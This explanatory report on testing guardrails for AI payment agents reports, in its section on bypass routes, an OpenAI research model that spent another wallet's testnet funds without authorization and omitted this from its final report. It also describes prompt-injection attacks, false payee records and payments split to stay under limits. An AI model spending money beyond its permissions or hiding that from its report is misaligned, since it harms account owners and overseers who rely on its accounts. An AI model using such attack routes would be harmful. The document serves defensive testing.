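Fixed attacks still have an advantage for comparing two versions of a system, because both versions face identical cases. Results from adaptive attacks depend on who is attacking and for how long. Ma and colleagues allowed six rounds and gave their attacker no knowledge of the defence. They cite Nasr and colleagues (2026), whose attackers had full knowledge of the defences and far more computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences. A low success rate for a weak attacker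 may only mean that the attacker stopped early.

A firm with a small budget can reasonably let the attacker adapt until an attack works, then fix the fault and add the attack to the regression suite. The attacker then has to start again because the fix has changed the system. If the firm blocks a second payment for the same invoice number, the attacker may next submit the same invoice under a new number.

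## What financial regulators require to be tested

Regulators require banks and brokers to test some of their automated controls, whereas a firm that pays its own suppliers can choose which tests to run. The binding rules, which are older than AI agents, include New York's Part 504 (in force since 2017), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2010 market-access rule, and an EU regulation on trading algorithms that has applied since 2018. Two US documents from 2026 mention agents, but one excludes them and neither is enforceable. None of this binds the invented firm, though some of it applies to the bank that holds its account.

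### Part 504 and the data behind a rule

Part 504, in the text Justia publishes as current to March 2024, requires each bank and money transmitter under New York State's supervision to run two programs. The first monitors transactions "after their execution" for signs of money laundering, so it alerts investigators only once the money has moved. The second matches names and accounts against the government's list to stop transactions that US sanctions prohibit, so it is the only one of the two that is a gate like the invented firm's policy engine.

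Both programs need end-to-end testing before and after they go into use. The regulation lists what tests of the monitoring program should review where relevant, and most of the items correspond to faults that could also affect rules A to D.

| The test reviews | An equivalent fault at the invented firm |
|---|---|
| Data mapping | An amount in cents arrives in a field meant for dollars |
| Transaction coding | A refund carries the code for a payment and raises the 24-hour total |
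| Scenario logic | Rule B's window resets at midnight |
| Output | The engine sends a payment to a person for approval, but the message reaches nobody |

The institution has a separate duty to keep analyzing whether its rules and their settings, including thresholds, are still relevant. It must also check that data passes completely and accurately from its source into both programs. Suppose a bank's payment system recorded 10,000 payments in a day and the monitor received 9,940. The monitor would miss the other 60 even if every scenario worked perfectly. The invented firm could run a similar check by comparing the bank's list of payments with the engine's ledger, since a payment missing from the ledger makes rule B's total too low.

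The sanctions program checks names against a list, as rule D does, but it blocks matches instead of allowing them. If "Hart and Sons" fails to match "Hart & Sons", rule D blocks a legitimate payment, but a sanctions filter lets a prohibited one through. Testers of sanctions filters therefore try altered spellings of listed names, and the regulation requires them to review the matching logic and its thresholds.

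Under Part 504, each institution decides how many cases to run and what error rate is acceptable, based on its assessment of its own risks.

### Sampling above and below an alert threshold

Testers can check the edge of an alert threshold with boundary values, as they would for rule A. Banks also check whether the threshold is set at the right level. They sample real activity from just above and just below it and ask investigators which cases look suspicious. The industry calls this above-the-line and below-the-line testing.

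Suppose a bank's monitor raises an alert when a customer receives more than $20,000 from abroad within seven days. The bank randomly picks 100 cases above that threshold and 100 below it, and investigators review them without knowing which group each came from.

| Seven-day total | Cases in a year | Reviewed | Suspicious | Estimate for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $20,000, up to $25,000 | 400 | 100 | 8 | 32 |
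| Above $15,000, up to $20,000 | 900 | 100 | 6 | 54 |

The monitor is probably missing more suspicious cases in the lower band than it catches in the upper one. Lowering the threshold to $15,000 would catch about 54 more a year, but investigators would have to review 900 more alerts. The samples are small, so the true number could be between about 20 and 113. Even if investigators had found nothing suspicious in the lower sample, that band could still contain as many as 27 cases.

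This method tests whether the written limit is set at the right amount, which edge tests assume. The invented firm could apply it to rule A by taking last year's invoices between $300 and $700 and asking the accounts department which ones a person should have seen before payment. The cleaner's $650 bill would then show up as a payment above the limit that nobody needed to stop. A badly set limit is a bigger problem for the firm than for the bank's monitoring team, because the firm's engine holds up the payment, while a monitor only creates an alert to review.

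But the sampling covers only the two bands, so it would miss a customer who receives $3,000 every week for a year, even if all the money is criminal.

### The US model guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve calls the new version SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

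The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends validating the models it covers, generally before first use. Testers might run a model on data from a period its developers didn't use, or compare its estimates with what later happened. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the guidance suggests limiting its use or watching it more closely.

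The revised guidance probably covers neither an AI agent nor a plain payment cap. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI and adopts a narrower definition of a model. The text of the guidance letter confirms both. It defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates, and it excludes deterministic rule-based software only if no such theory underpins the software's design or use. A $500 limit that a manager picked is therefore outside the guidance. If a bank derived the $500 from a statistical estimate of fraud losses, the exclusion would be less clear, and the bank would at least have reason to validate the estimate.

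The old guidance could be read more broadly. Sullivan & Cromwell note that it gave "measuring compliance with internal limits" as an example of a model's use. That sounds much like rule B. A 2021 statement on money-laundering systems was narrower and did not count a simple tool that flagged transactions on a single factor as a model. The new guidance replaced both the old guidance and the 2021 statement.

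A bank's general risk management governs an agent behind fixed rules. A footnote in SR 26-2 says that a bank's existing risk-management and governance practices should guide its controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The bank therefore has to decide how to test the agent and the rules around it. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, but regulators can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. A bank could have trouble defending a decision to let an agent make payments without ever testing the agent's daily limit.

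The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, that the three regulators would soon ask for public comment on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. They do not seem to have done so by the end of November 2026. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has published a request that mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes it as a consultation on technology examinations.

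### What OCC examiners may ask about an agent

On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for its examiners, announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) suggests judging a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could therefore pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), payment agents that act on their own are in the highest of four risk levels.

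Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, under the framework, the range, rigor, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how much is at stake. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that, under the same framework, validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or a supplier can change it. A bank with a payment agent can therefore rerun the engine's regression suite whenever someone changes the rules or the software, but it has to test the agent again whenever the supplier updates the language model, even if the bank has changed nothing.

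Human approval needs testing too. PYMNTS reports that the OCC doesn't consider it real oversight when a person merely clicks "approve." A bank could test its reviewers by disconnecting the payment system, adding to their queue a few payments they should refuse, and counting how many they approve.

The framework creates no requirements, so examiners can't cite a bank for departing from it, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to grade themselves against it. Examiners can still ask about the subject. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) cites people who told Reuters that US regulators were already asking banks what limits they place on agents and what prevents an agent from exceeding its authority. A record of tests would help a bank answer both questions.

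### The market-access rule and Knight Capital

The SEC's rule 15c3-5 is closer to the invented firm's situation than anything in US bank guidance, because it requires controls that act before an order reaches the market. A broker with direct access to an exchange must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, as well as erroneous orders, including those that are too large or appear to be duplicates. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule makes no exception for AI agents, so orders that a customer's agent places through such a broker must pass the same controls.

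The rule doesn't prescribe particular tests, but the SEC's first case under it showed what can happen without them. The SEC's October 2013 order against Knight Capital Americas, a large US broker, describes a failure that had developed over years.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter the router used to determine when a customer's order was complete, and didn't retest Power Peg afterwards. In July 2012 Knight installed code for a new type of order, which reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

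On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag triggered Power Peg. The counter no longer worked for that function, so the server kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders were complete. Knight's staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made them run Power Peg as well. Within 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million on the unwanted positions and later paid a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

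The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but no automatic control enforced it. Staff were supposed to watch the account on a screen that showed positions after the trades had happened. The SEC also faulted Knight's procedures for installing code and responding to incidents, and found its annual review of the controls inadequate.

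The order doesn't say which tests would have prevented the loss, but most of the faults correspond to a fairly ordinary one.

| Fault at Knight | Test that would probably have exposed it |
|---|---|
| One server lacked the new code | Compare the installed code on all eight servers |
| The new flag still activated an old function | Send the new type of order to a server running the old code |
| The old function no longer knew when to stop | In a regression suite, submit an order for 1,000 shares and check that the router buys only 1,000 |
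| Nothing compared outgoing orders with incoming ones | Add surplus orders to a simulated stream and check that something blocks them |
| The $2 million limit blocked nothing | Propose a trade that would take the account just over $2 million |
| Staff didn't act on 97 automated emails sent before trading began | Send a practice warning and time the response |
| Removing the new code made the problem worse | Rehearse the removal on a copy of the system |

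Some of these tests are easier to think of in hindsight. Knight's staff had little reason to test a function they believed was out of use, but they could have compared the servers or checked a trade just over $2 million without knowing about Power Peg.

The invented firm could have the same problem if its policy engine runs on several servers. Suppose one of eight servers still has an old version without rule A. A $600 test payment sent to a random server has a one in eight chance of reaching the faulty one, so the tester needs to send a payment to each server.

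Testing can also cause losses. According to the same SEC order, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster drill in October 2011, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using that data on Monday morning, which lost Knight nearly $7.5 million. A firm that tests its agent against a simulated bank should check that the agent is using the right bank connection, clock and payee list before live payments resume.

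### EU tests for trading algorithms

The EU is more specific about testing. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which supplements the EU's main law on securities markets, requires an investment firm to test a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The firm must run these tests in an environment separate from live trading, and a person designated by senior management must authorize the deployment. In specified cases, the firm must also run a conformance test, which checks that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's system.

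The algorithm then goes into live use under preset limits on the number of financial instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of markets it can reach. The invented firm might similarly limit its agent for a month to paying four suppliers, with a maximum of $200 per payment.

Each year the firm must also test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. If the invented firm's agent had proposed at most 11 payments in ten minutes, the equivalent test would use 22, and the correct engine would still allow only five under rule C. The test might reveal an engine that miscounts when payments arrive together.

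The regulation also requires certain controls, including one that switches an algorithm off after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated person turns it back on. A control like this could have cut Knight's losses sharply if it had covered the router. Rule C only slows a faulty agent, so the agent could keep paying all night.

These rules probably reach some AI agents, although the EU wrote them with conventional software in mind. EU law treats trading as algorithmic when a computer automatically decides details such as an order's timing, price or quantity with little or no human involvement. An agent that chooses and places its own trades appears to meet that definition. Under the regulation, tests should ensure that an algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, which is much harder to establish for a language model than for a fixed limit on the model's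 orders.

### Supervised tests with real payments in the UK

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs a voluntary programme, AI Live Testing, in which selected firms test AI in live services under its supervision. Applicants need a system that is ready for real use. GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes the programme's second group, which began in April 2026. The group's eight firms included Barclays, Lloyds and UBS, and GoCardless was the only payment provider.

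GoCardless staff tried to break a demonstration version of the company's donation agent before it launched with the anti-poverty charity Trussell in September. Donors could set up a recurring donation by Direct Debit, a UK system in which the payer authorizes an organization to collect money from a bank account. They confirmed the payment in a GoCardless checkout inside the chat. GoCardless has since added one-off payments.

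Real donors may ask questions and change their minds in ways testers don't expect, and a live payment has to pass through the actual banking system. The possible losses were also small, because donors can cancel a Direct Debit at any time and the scheme's guarantee entitles them to a refund if a payment goes wrong. A firm planning its own live test could likewise start with payments it can reverse.

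The trial provides little evidence about agents that spend money without asking, because each donor had to confirm the payment. The trial also didn't test whether a rule set would stop an agent that tried to pay too much or pay the wrong person. GoCardless says the trial validated its view that payments directly between bank accounts suit agents best, but it doesn't report how many payments the agent handled, how many errors occurred or how card payments would have compared. The FCA plans to publish its own evaluation of the group in the first quarter of 2027.

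GoCardless also found that existing payment rules, which assume that a person gives the instruction, don't make clear who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. In a survey it commissioned, 44% of respondents thought the company providing the agent should correct the mistake. Until regulators or contracts settle this, a firm testing an agent with other people's money needs to decide beforehand who will refund them for its mistakes.

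## What a passed suite shows about attacks it does not contain

These requirements leave open how much a passed test shows about an attack nobody has tried yet. People who rely on fixed rules argue that a good rule ignores how an attacker words a request, so most new attacks are old test cases with different wording. People who rely on paid attackers and live trials reply that a thief will look for payments the rules permit, which no test suite flags.

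### Nine attack goals and three rules

The best evidence for the first view comes from AgentDojo's banking tasks. Yu and colleagues used their compiler, NOMOS, to turn a banking policy into three rules that together cover all nine of the benchmark's attack goals.

| The rule blocks | Attack goals it covers |
|---|---|
| A payment to someone the account holder hasn't named and who isn't in the account's transaction history | 7 |
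| A new password that didn't come from the account holder | 1 |
| Any change the account holder didn't ask for | 1 |

Each of the nine goals ran twice against each of 16 tasks, for 288 runs. Without the rules, the attacker succeeded in 134 of them. With the rules, the agent tried to use the attacker's account number or password in 122 runs, and the engine blocked every attempt. Adding an adaptive attack and a second agent model brought the total to 572 runs. The agent tried in 240 of these, and no money reached the attacker.

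Defences that only ask the model to be careful did much worse on the same tasks. Attacks still succeeded 36.5% of the time when the software labelled untrusted text as such, and 31.9% of the time when it repeated the user's request.

Yu and colleagues also explain why so few rules are enough. The engine can check only a fixed set of conditions, such as whether the payee is unknown. Let π(x) be the conditions that attack x must meet to reach its goal. The verdict depends only on π(x), so two attacks with the same π(x) get the same verdict, even if they are worded completely differently. The number of rules a firm needs therefore grows with the number of different sets π(x), which may be far smaller than the number of attacks.

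The argument is sound, but its value depends on how often a new attack produces a new set. Nine goals are too few to estimate this reliably. A standard way to estimate the chance that the next observation belongs to a new class is to divide the number of classes seen exactly once by the number of observations. Two of the three classes have a single member, so the estimate is 2/9, or 22%. Even that is generous, because the benchmark was already public when Yu and colleagues wrote the banking policy.

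The engine also refuses legitimate payments that meet the same conditions as attacks. In one ordinary task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the payee's account number appears only in the bill. If a thief plants an account number in a bill, a payment to that account meets the same conditions, so the engine refuses both payments.

### Harmful payments that the rules allowed

In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent followed the planted instruction but paid someone the attacker hadn't intended. In all eight, the attacker wanted a payment whose text included the account number of the user's recent dinner companion. The agent instead sent the money to the companion or, in one run, to another payee in the account's history. These eight runs were a quarter of the 32 with that attack goal.

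The eight payments totaled only $710. With the second model, 11 of 140 runs ended in payments like these, totaling $41,250. Four payments of $10,000 each made up most of that, all during a task in which the user had only asked a question. The attacker gains nothing unless the payee is an accomplice, but the account holder still loses the money.

Yu and colleagues describe these payments as permitted, and the policy's clause on payees does permit them. But another clause forbids any change that the account holder didn't ask for, which, read literally, includes a transfer that only a planted message requested. The engine allowed the payments because it counts any payment to a known payee as requested. That looks like a wrongful allow, and a test written from the second clause could have caught it, so part of this evidence against rule suites comes from a missing test.

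In a clearer example from AgentDojo's travel tasks, an agent emailed the user's passport and credit card numbers to an address the user had named in the request. The policy forbids sending such details only if the user hasn't named the address, so the engine correctly allowed the email.

A regression suite that takes its expected verdicts from the written policy only checks whether the engine blocks the actions the policy forbids and allows the rest. If the engine matches the policy perfectly, every test passes, but harmful actions that the policy doesn't forbid still go through. Adding more cases doesn't help, because their expected verdicts come from the same policy.

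The suite can even make such a gap harder to close. Suppose one of the invented firm's tests passes only if the rules allow the agent to pay $480 to an approved supplier. If the firm later requires a matching purchase order, that test fails, and an engineer in a hurry might weaken the new rule to make the test pass.

A better rule isn't always possible. If a payment the firm owes and one it doesn't owe are identical in every field the engine reads, any rule will treat them alike. The engine needs other information, such as the purchase order, before a rule can separate them.

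### Five ways a new attack can get through

The gaps differ in what the firm would have to change to close them.

| Gap | Example at the invented firm | Why the tests still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted but harmful payments | The agent pays $480 to an approved supplier to whom the firm owes nothing | The policy permits the payment |
| Harm spread over accounts, agents or windows | A dishonest supplier receives $2,000 a day for a month | No written limit covers a month |
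| False facts fed to a correct rule | A thief's bank details replace an approved supplier's | The tests use a correct payee list |
| Routes that bypass the engine | The agent finds a company card number in an old email and uses it | The tests send every call to the engine |
| Behaviour that changes once people know the limit | A supplier starts sending invoices for $495 | The test data is older than the limit |

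The first gap may be the largest. At Level 4 of APort Vault, where the rules allowed documented payments to one recipient, Uchibeke found that 809 of the 1,293 attack messages led all 14 models to make a permitted payment. Nobody judged whether those payments were legitimate, so the 809 messages can't be counted as successful thefts.

Tests of split payments catch harm spread over time or across accounts only if a written rule limits the total. The four $10,000 payments passed because the banking rules didn't limit the total. Rule B would have capped that loss at $2,000 a day.

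False facts are dangerous mainly when they get into the records the engine checks, rather than just the conversation. The forged bank confirmations in Uchibeke's contest fooled some models but never the engine. An attacker who changes the payee list gets past the engine without misleading any model. For policies that approve anyone in the transaction history, Yu and colleagues suggest also checking the direction or age of the past payment, or asking the user to confirm. The invented firm should also test how a supplier's bank details get changed, starting with a request from someone who isn't the supplier.

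An incident at OpenAI illustrates the fourth gap. OpenAI had asked a research model to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype on a test network, where the tokens have no market value, but had not given it a funded wallet or permission to spend from any it found. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), the model derived accounts from publicly known recovery phrases, checked 362 addresses, and spent from one that held enough testnet ETH. The model's final report left this out. In its own account, published in October 2026, OpenAI concludes that a model can decide that spending someone's money is harmless and go ahead without asking the owner.

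The incident matters here because the money came from a wallet that no limit on the operator's own accounts would have covered. There was no attacker, and the reports don't describe a failure of the payment engine. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* notes that the wallet paid network fees and transferred nothing to another wallet, so a test that looked only for transfers to unapproved payees would have missed it. A firm could test for this behavior by leaving a decoy card number in the agent's sandbox mailbox, blocking payment of an invoice, and watching whether the agent uses the card.

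### When people know the limit

Cash reporting in the United States shows how a published threshold changes behaviour. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they add up a customer's deposits over a business day. To avoid the report, some people split larger sums into smaller deposits on different days. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime in 1986, and it is a crime even if the money is legal. Each deposit is below the threshold, so a test of the reporting rule would pass on every one.

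Even honest suppliers could respond to rule A in the same way. If the agent pays a $495 invoice in an hour while a $900 invoice waits three days for a person, a supplier will soon learn to send two invoices. Someone who sees only whether each amount passes can find a limit between one cent and $10,000, to the nearest cent, in about 20 attempts by halving the remaining range each time.

This weakens replay in particular. Replaying last year's invoices shows what rule A would have done to them. But suppliers wrote those invoices without knowing about the $500 limit, so the results are a poor guide to how the rule will handle the invoices they send after six months of dealing with the agent.

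### The arithmetic of zero failures

A test with no failures still leaves room for a small failure rate. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attacks in a test fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 independent attacks with no successes, the true success rate could still be about 1%.

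APort Vault recorded no forbidden payments in 69,297 runs with the engine in place. Treating every run as independent gives an upper bound of 3/69,297, or 0.004%, on the rate of forbidden payments. But these runs came from 790 sessions, each replayed many times across different models. Counting sessions instead gives a bound of 3/790, or 0.38%, 88 times as high.

The right figure depends on how similar the runs in a session are. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of runs per session (about 88) and ρ measures their similarity, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. At ρ = 0.1, the 69,297 runs are equivalent to about 7,200 independent ones, and the bound is 0.04%. Because ρ can't be estimated from results with no failures, the cautious figure of 0.38%, which Uchibeke quotes, is the sensible choice.

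Neither figure bounds the success rate of a different kind of attack. The calculation assumes that the next attack comes from the same population as those in the contest, which were all messages that people typed to a single simulated bank agent. Suppose 95% of the attacks on a firm are like that, and the other 5% use a false supplier record, which nobody in the contest could create. If every attack with a false record works, at least 5% of all attacks succeed, about 13 times the cautious bound. Running the contest a million more times would lower the bound without changing that 5%.

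Real attackers make this worse because they repeat what works. Once a thief finds that false records get through, nearly all of the next attacks will use them, and their share of attacks could rise from 5% to 90% within a week.

People who favour fixed rules can support their strongest claim without this calculation. If the engine compares names correctly, it will always refuse an unlisted payee. Analysing the rule can establish this without running any attacks, but it can't show that a listed payee is owed the money.

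### Withholding whole families of attacks

One remedy is for the firm to withhold some attacks from the people who write the rules and use them only for a final test. It should withhold whole families, such as all attacks that use a false record. If it withholds a random fifth of its attacks instead, the rule writers will probably see close copies of the withheld ones. For example, the 103 forged confirmations in Uchibeke's collection came from only eight sessions. A random split would put about 82 of them in the writers' set and 21 in the final test, and blocking those 21 would be little evidence that the rules can block new kinds of attack.

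Yu and colleagues' results on AgentDojo's workplace messaging tasks come close to a test of this kind, though they didn't plan it as one. They wrote a new policy for those tasks and compiled it using the conditions they had developed for banking, which couldn't check where a web link came from, for instance. Attacks still succeeded in 18.1% of runs, down from 70.5% without any rules.

Adding two more conditions reduced the attack success rate only to 14.3%, because some of the compiled rules checked an input that the tool didn't have. After a further check corrected those rules, no attack succeeded. But the agent then completed only 14.3% of its ordinary tasks, down from 90.5%, because much of its normal work involved links and channels that the user hadn't named. The rules did extend to a new domain, but only after people had seen what it required, and few firms would accept such a large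 drop in completed tasks.

For a payment agent, the test should count any money the firm didn't want to spend, even when the policy permits the payment. Otherwise, the test would miss a withheld family of attacks that leads to permitted but harmful payments. Some withheld families should also be attacks that only an employee or supplier could attempt.

The main difficulty is getting enough families. If ten withheld families all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of such families that would succeed is 26%. (The 3/n shortcut, which is less accurate for small n, gives 30%.) Bringing the bound below 5% takes 59 families, all of which must fail. Few firms could think of 59 distinct families, and even those wouldn't be a random sample of what thieves will try. Each family can also be used only once, because if it succeeds, the rule writers have to see it to fix the problem.

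A failure is easier to interpret than a pass. If even one withheld family of attacks succeeds, that proves the rules have a gap and shows where it is, so a firm should withhold families even if it can withhold only five.

### Limiting the loss whatever the cause

Some controls don't depend on recognizing the attack. The invented firm could give the agent its own bank account with no overdraft, put $2,000 in it each morning, and withdraw whatever is left each night. A mistake in the rules, a false supplier record or a stolen credential for that account could then cost at most $2,000 a day.

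To test this, the firm should switch off the policy engine in a sandbox and have the agent spend until the simulated bank refuses a payment. A test with the engine running would usually stop at rule B's limit and wouldn't show whether the account's own limit works. The firm also needs to confirm with its real bank that no payment type can push the balance below zero.

The total loss is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices. With a limit of $2,000 and weekly reconciliation, that is $14,000. OpenAI discovered its model's use of the wallet 91 days after it happened, and an unnoticed theft would cost $182,000 over that period. Checking the accounts every week would therefore prevent more loss than halving the daily limit and leaving the accounts unchecked for three months.

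Such a cap is the best answer to attacks that nobody has thought of, because it doesn't depend on predicting them. But it covers only the money in that account, so an agent that finds a director's card or someone else's wallet can still spend from those. A low balance also blocks legitimate payments on days when several invoices fall due, so the firm may have to move money in by hand.

### Starting small

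A firm can also start with few payments and raise the limits in steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company then paused access. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. Neither source is about payments, but a payment agent also receives invoices and replies that its testers didn't write.

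The invented firm might cap payments at $200 a day for the first month, which limits the loss to $6,000 over 30 days. If the agent makes 300 payments that month and the accounts department finds nothing wrong with them, the rate of bad payments is probably below 1%. That is useful evidence about ordinary mistakes, provided someone checks all 300 against what the firm owed.

A quiet month at a low payment limit is weak evidence about theft at a higher one, because raising the limit changes who has a reason to attack. If the firm has announced that its $200 daily limit will rise to $2,000 in the spring, a thief who has found a way in might wait for the increase rather than reveal it for $200 a day. The firm should return to frequent checks after every increase, even if the previous stage went perfectly.

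### Watching for payments just under a limit

If suppliers adapt to rule A, their invoice amounts should pile up just below the limit. Economists call such a pile-up next to a threshold "bunching". It usually comes with a shortage just above the limit, because amounts that would have fallen there have moved below it.

| Invoice amount | Last year | First year with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $400.00 to $449.99 | 40 | 43 |
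| $450.00 to $500.00 | 38 | 61 |
| $500.01 to $550.00 | 30 | 12 |

In this invented example, the middle band has gained 23 invoices and the band above it has lost 18. With counts this small, a gain as large as the middle band's would happen by chance about one time in 50. The drop above the limit makes chance a less likely explanation. The firm should then look for pairs of invoices from the same supplier arriving close together, since two invoices for $480 might be a single order for $960.

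The firm can test this monitor by adding split invoices to a copy of last year's records and counting how many it takes to trigger an alert. Some alerts will be false, because a supplier may happen to charge $495 for a popular product. The monitor also needs months of data and raises its alert only after the firm has paid.

People can adapt to the monitor too. A supplier who knows that the firm watches the band from $450 to $500 can send invoices for $380. The firm can counter this by sending a random 5% of all payments to a person for review, which leaves no threshold to learn. The chance that n bad payments all avoid review is 0.95ⁿ, which falls to about half after 14 payments and to 5% after 59. At four payments of $500 a day, a thief would need 15 days to make 59 payments and would have taken $29,500 by then. Random review therefore works best with a low cap, and it works only if the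 reviewer would recognize a bad payment.

### A trial that would settle the dispute

Supporters and opponents of rules are each partly right because they count different things. Supporters count payments that the policy forbids, and well-tested rules do stop these even when the attack is new. Opponents count money the firm didn't want to spend. A useful trial would have to count both on the same attacks.

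The firm would freeze its rules and pay outsiders for any loss they cause in a simulation, whether or not the payment breaks a rule. The outsiders could play suppliers, submit false bank details and return over several weeks. They would not see the rules, but could learn from which payments went through. An accountant who doesn't know the engine's verdicts would decide which payments the firm owed. Every successful attack would be a forbidden payment that the engine allowed, a harmful payment that the rules permitted, or a payment that never reached the engine.

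After each round, the firm would add the rules it needed and invite new outsiders. If the number of new rules fell towards zero while the outsiders kept inventing new attacks, and the agent could still pay ordinary invoices, that would be strong evidence that attacks reduce to a few classes. If each round kept finding harmful payments that the rules permitted, passing the suite would be little evidence that the rules could stop a new attack. The existing benchmarks can't be used to tell which outcome is more likely, because APort Vault's headline result counts only payments to forbidden recipients, and AgentDojo's attackers can't add false records to the account's history.
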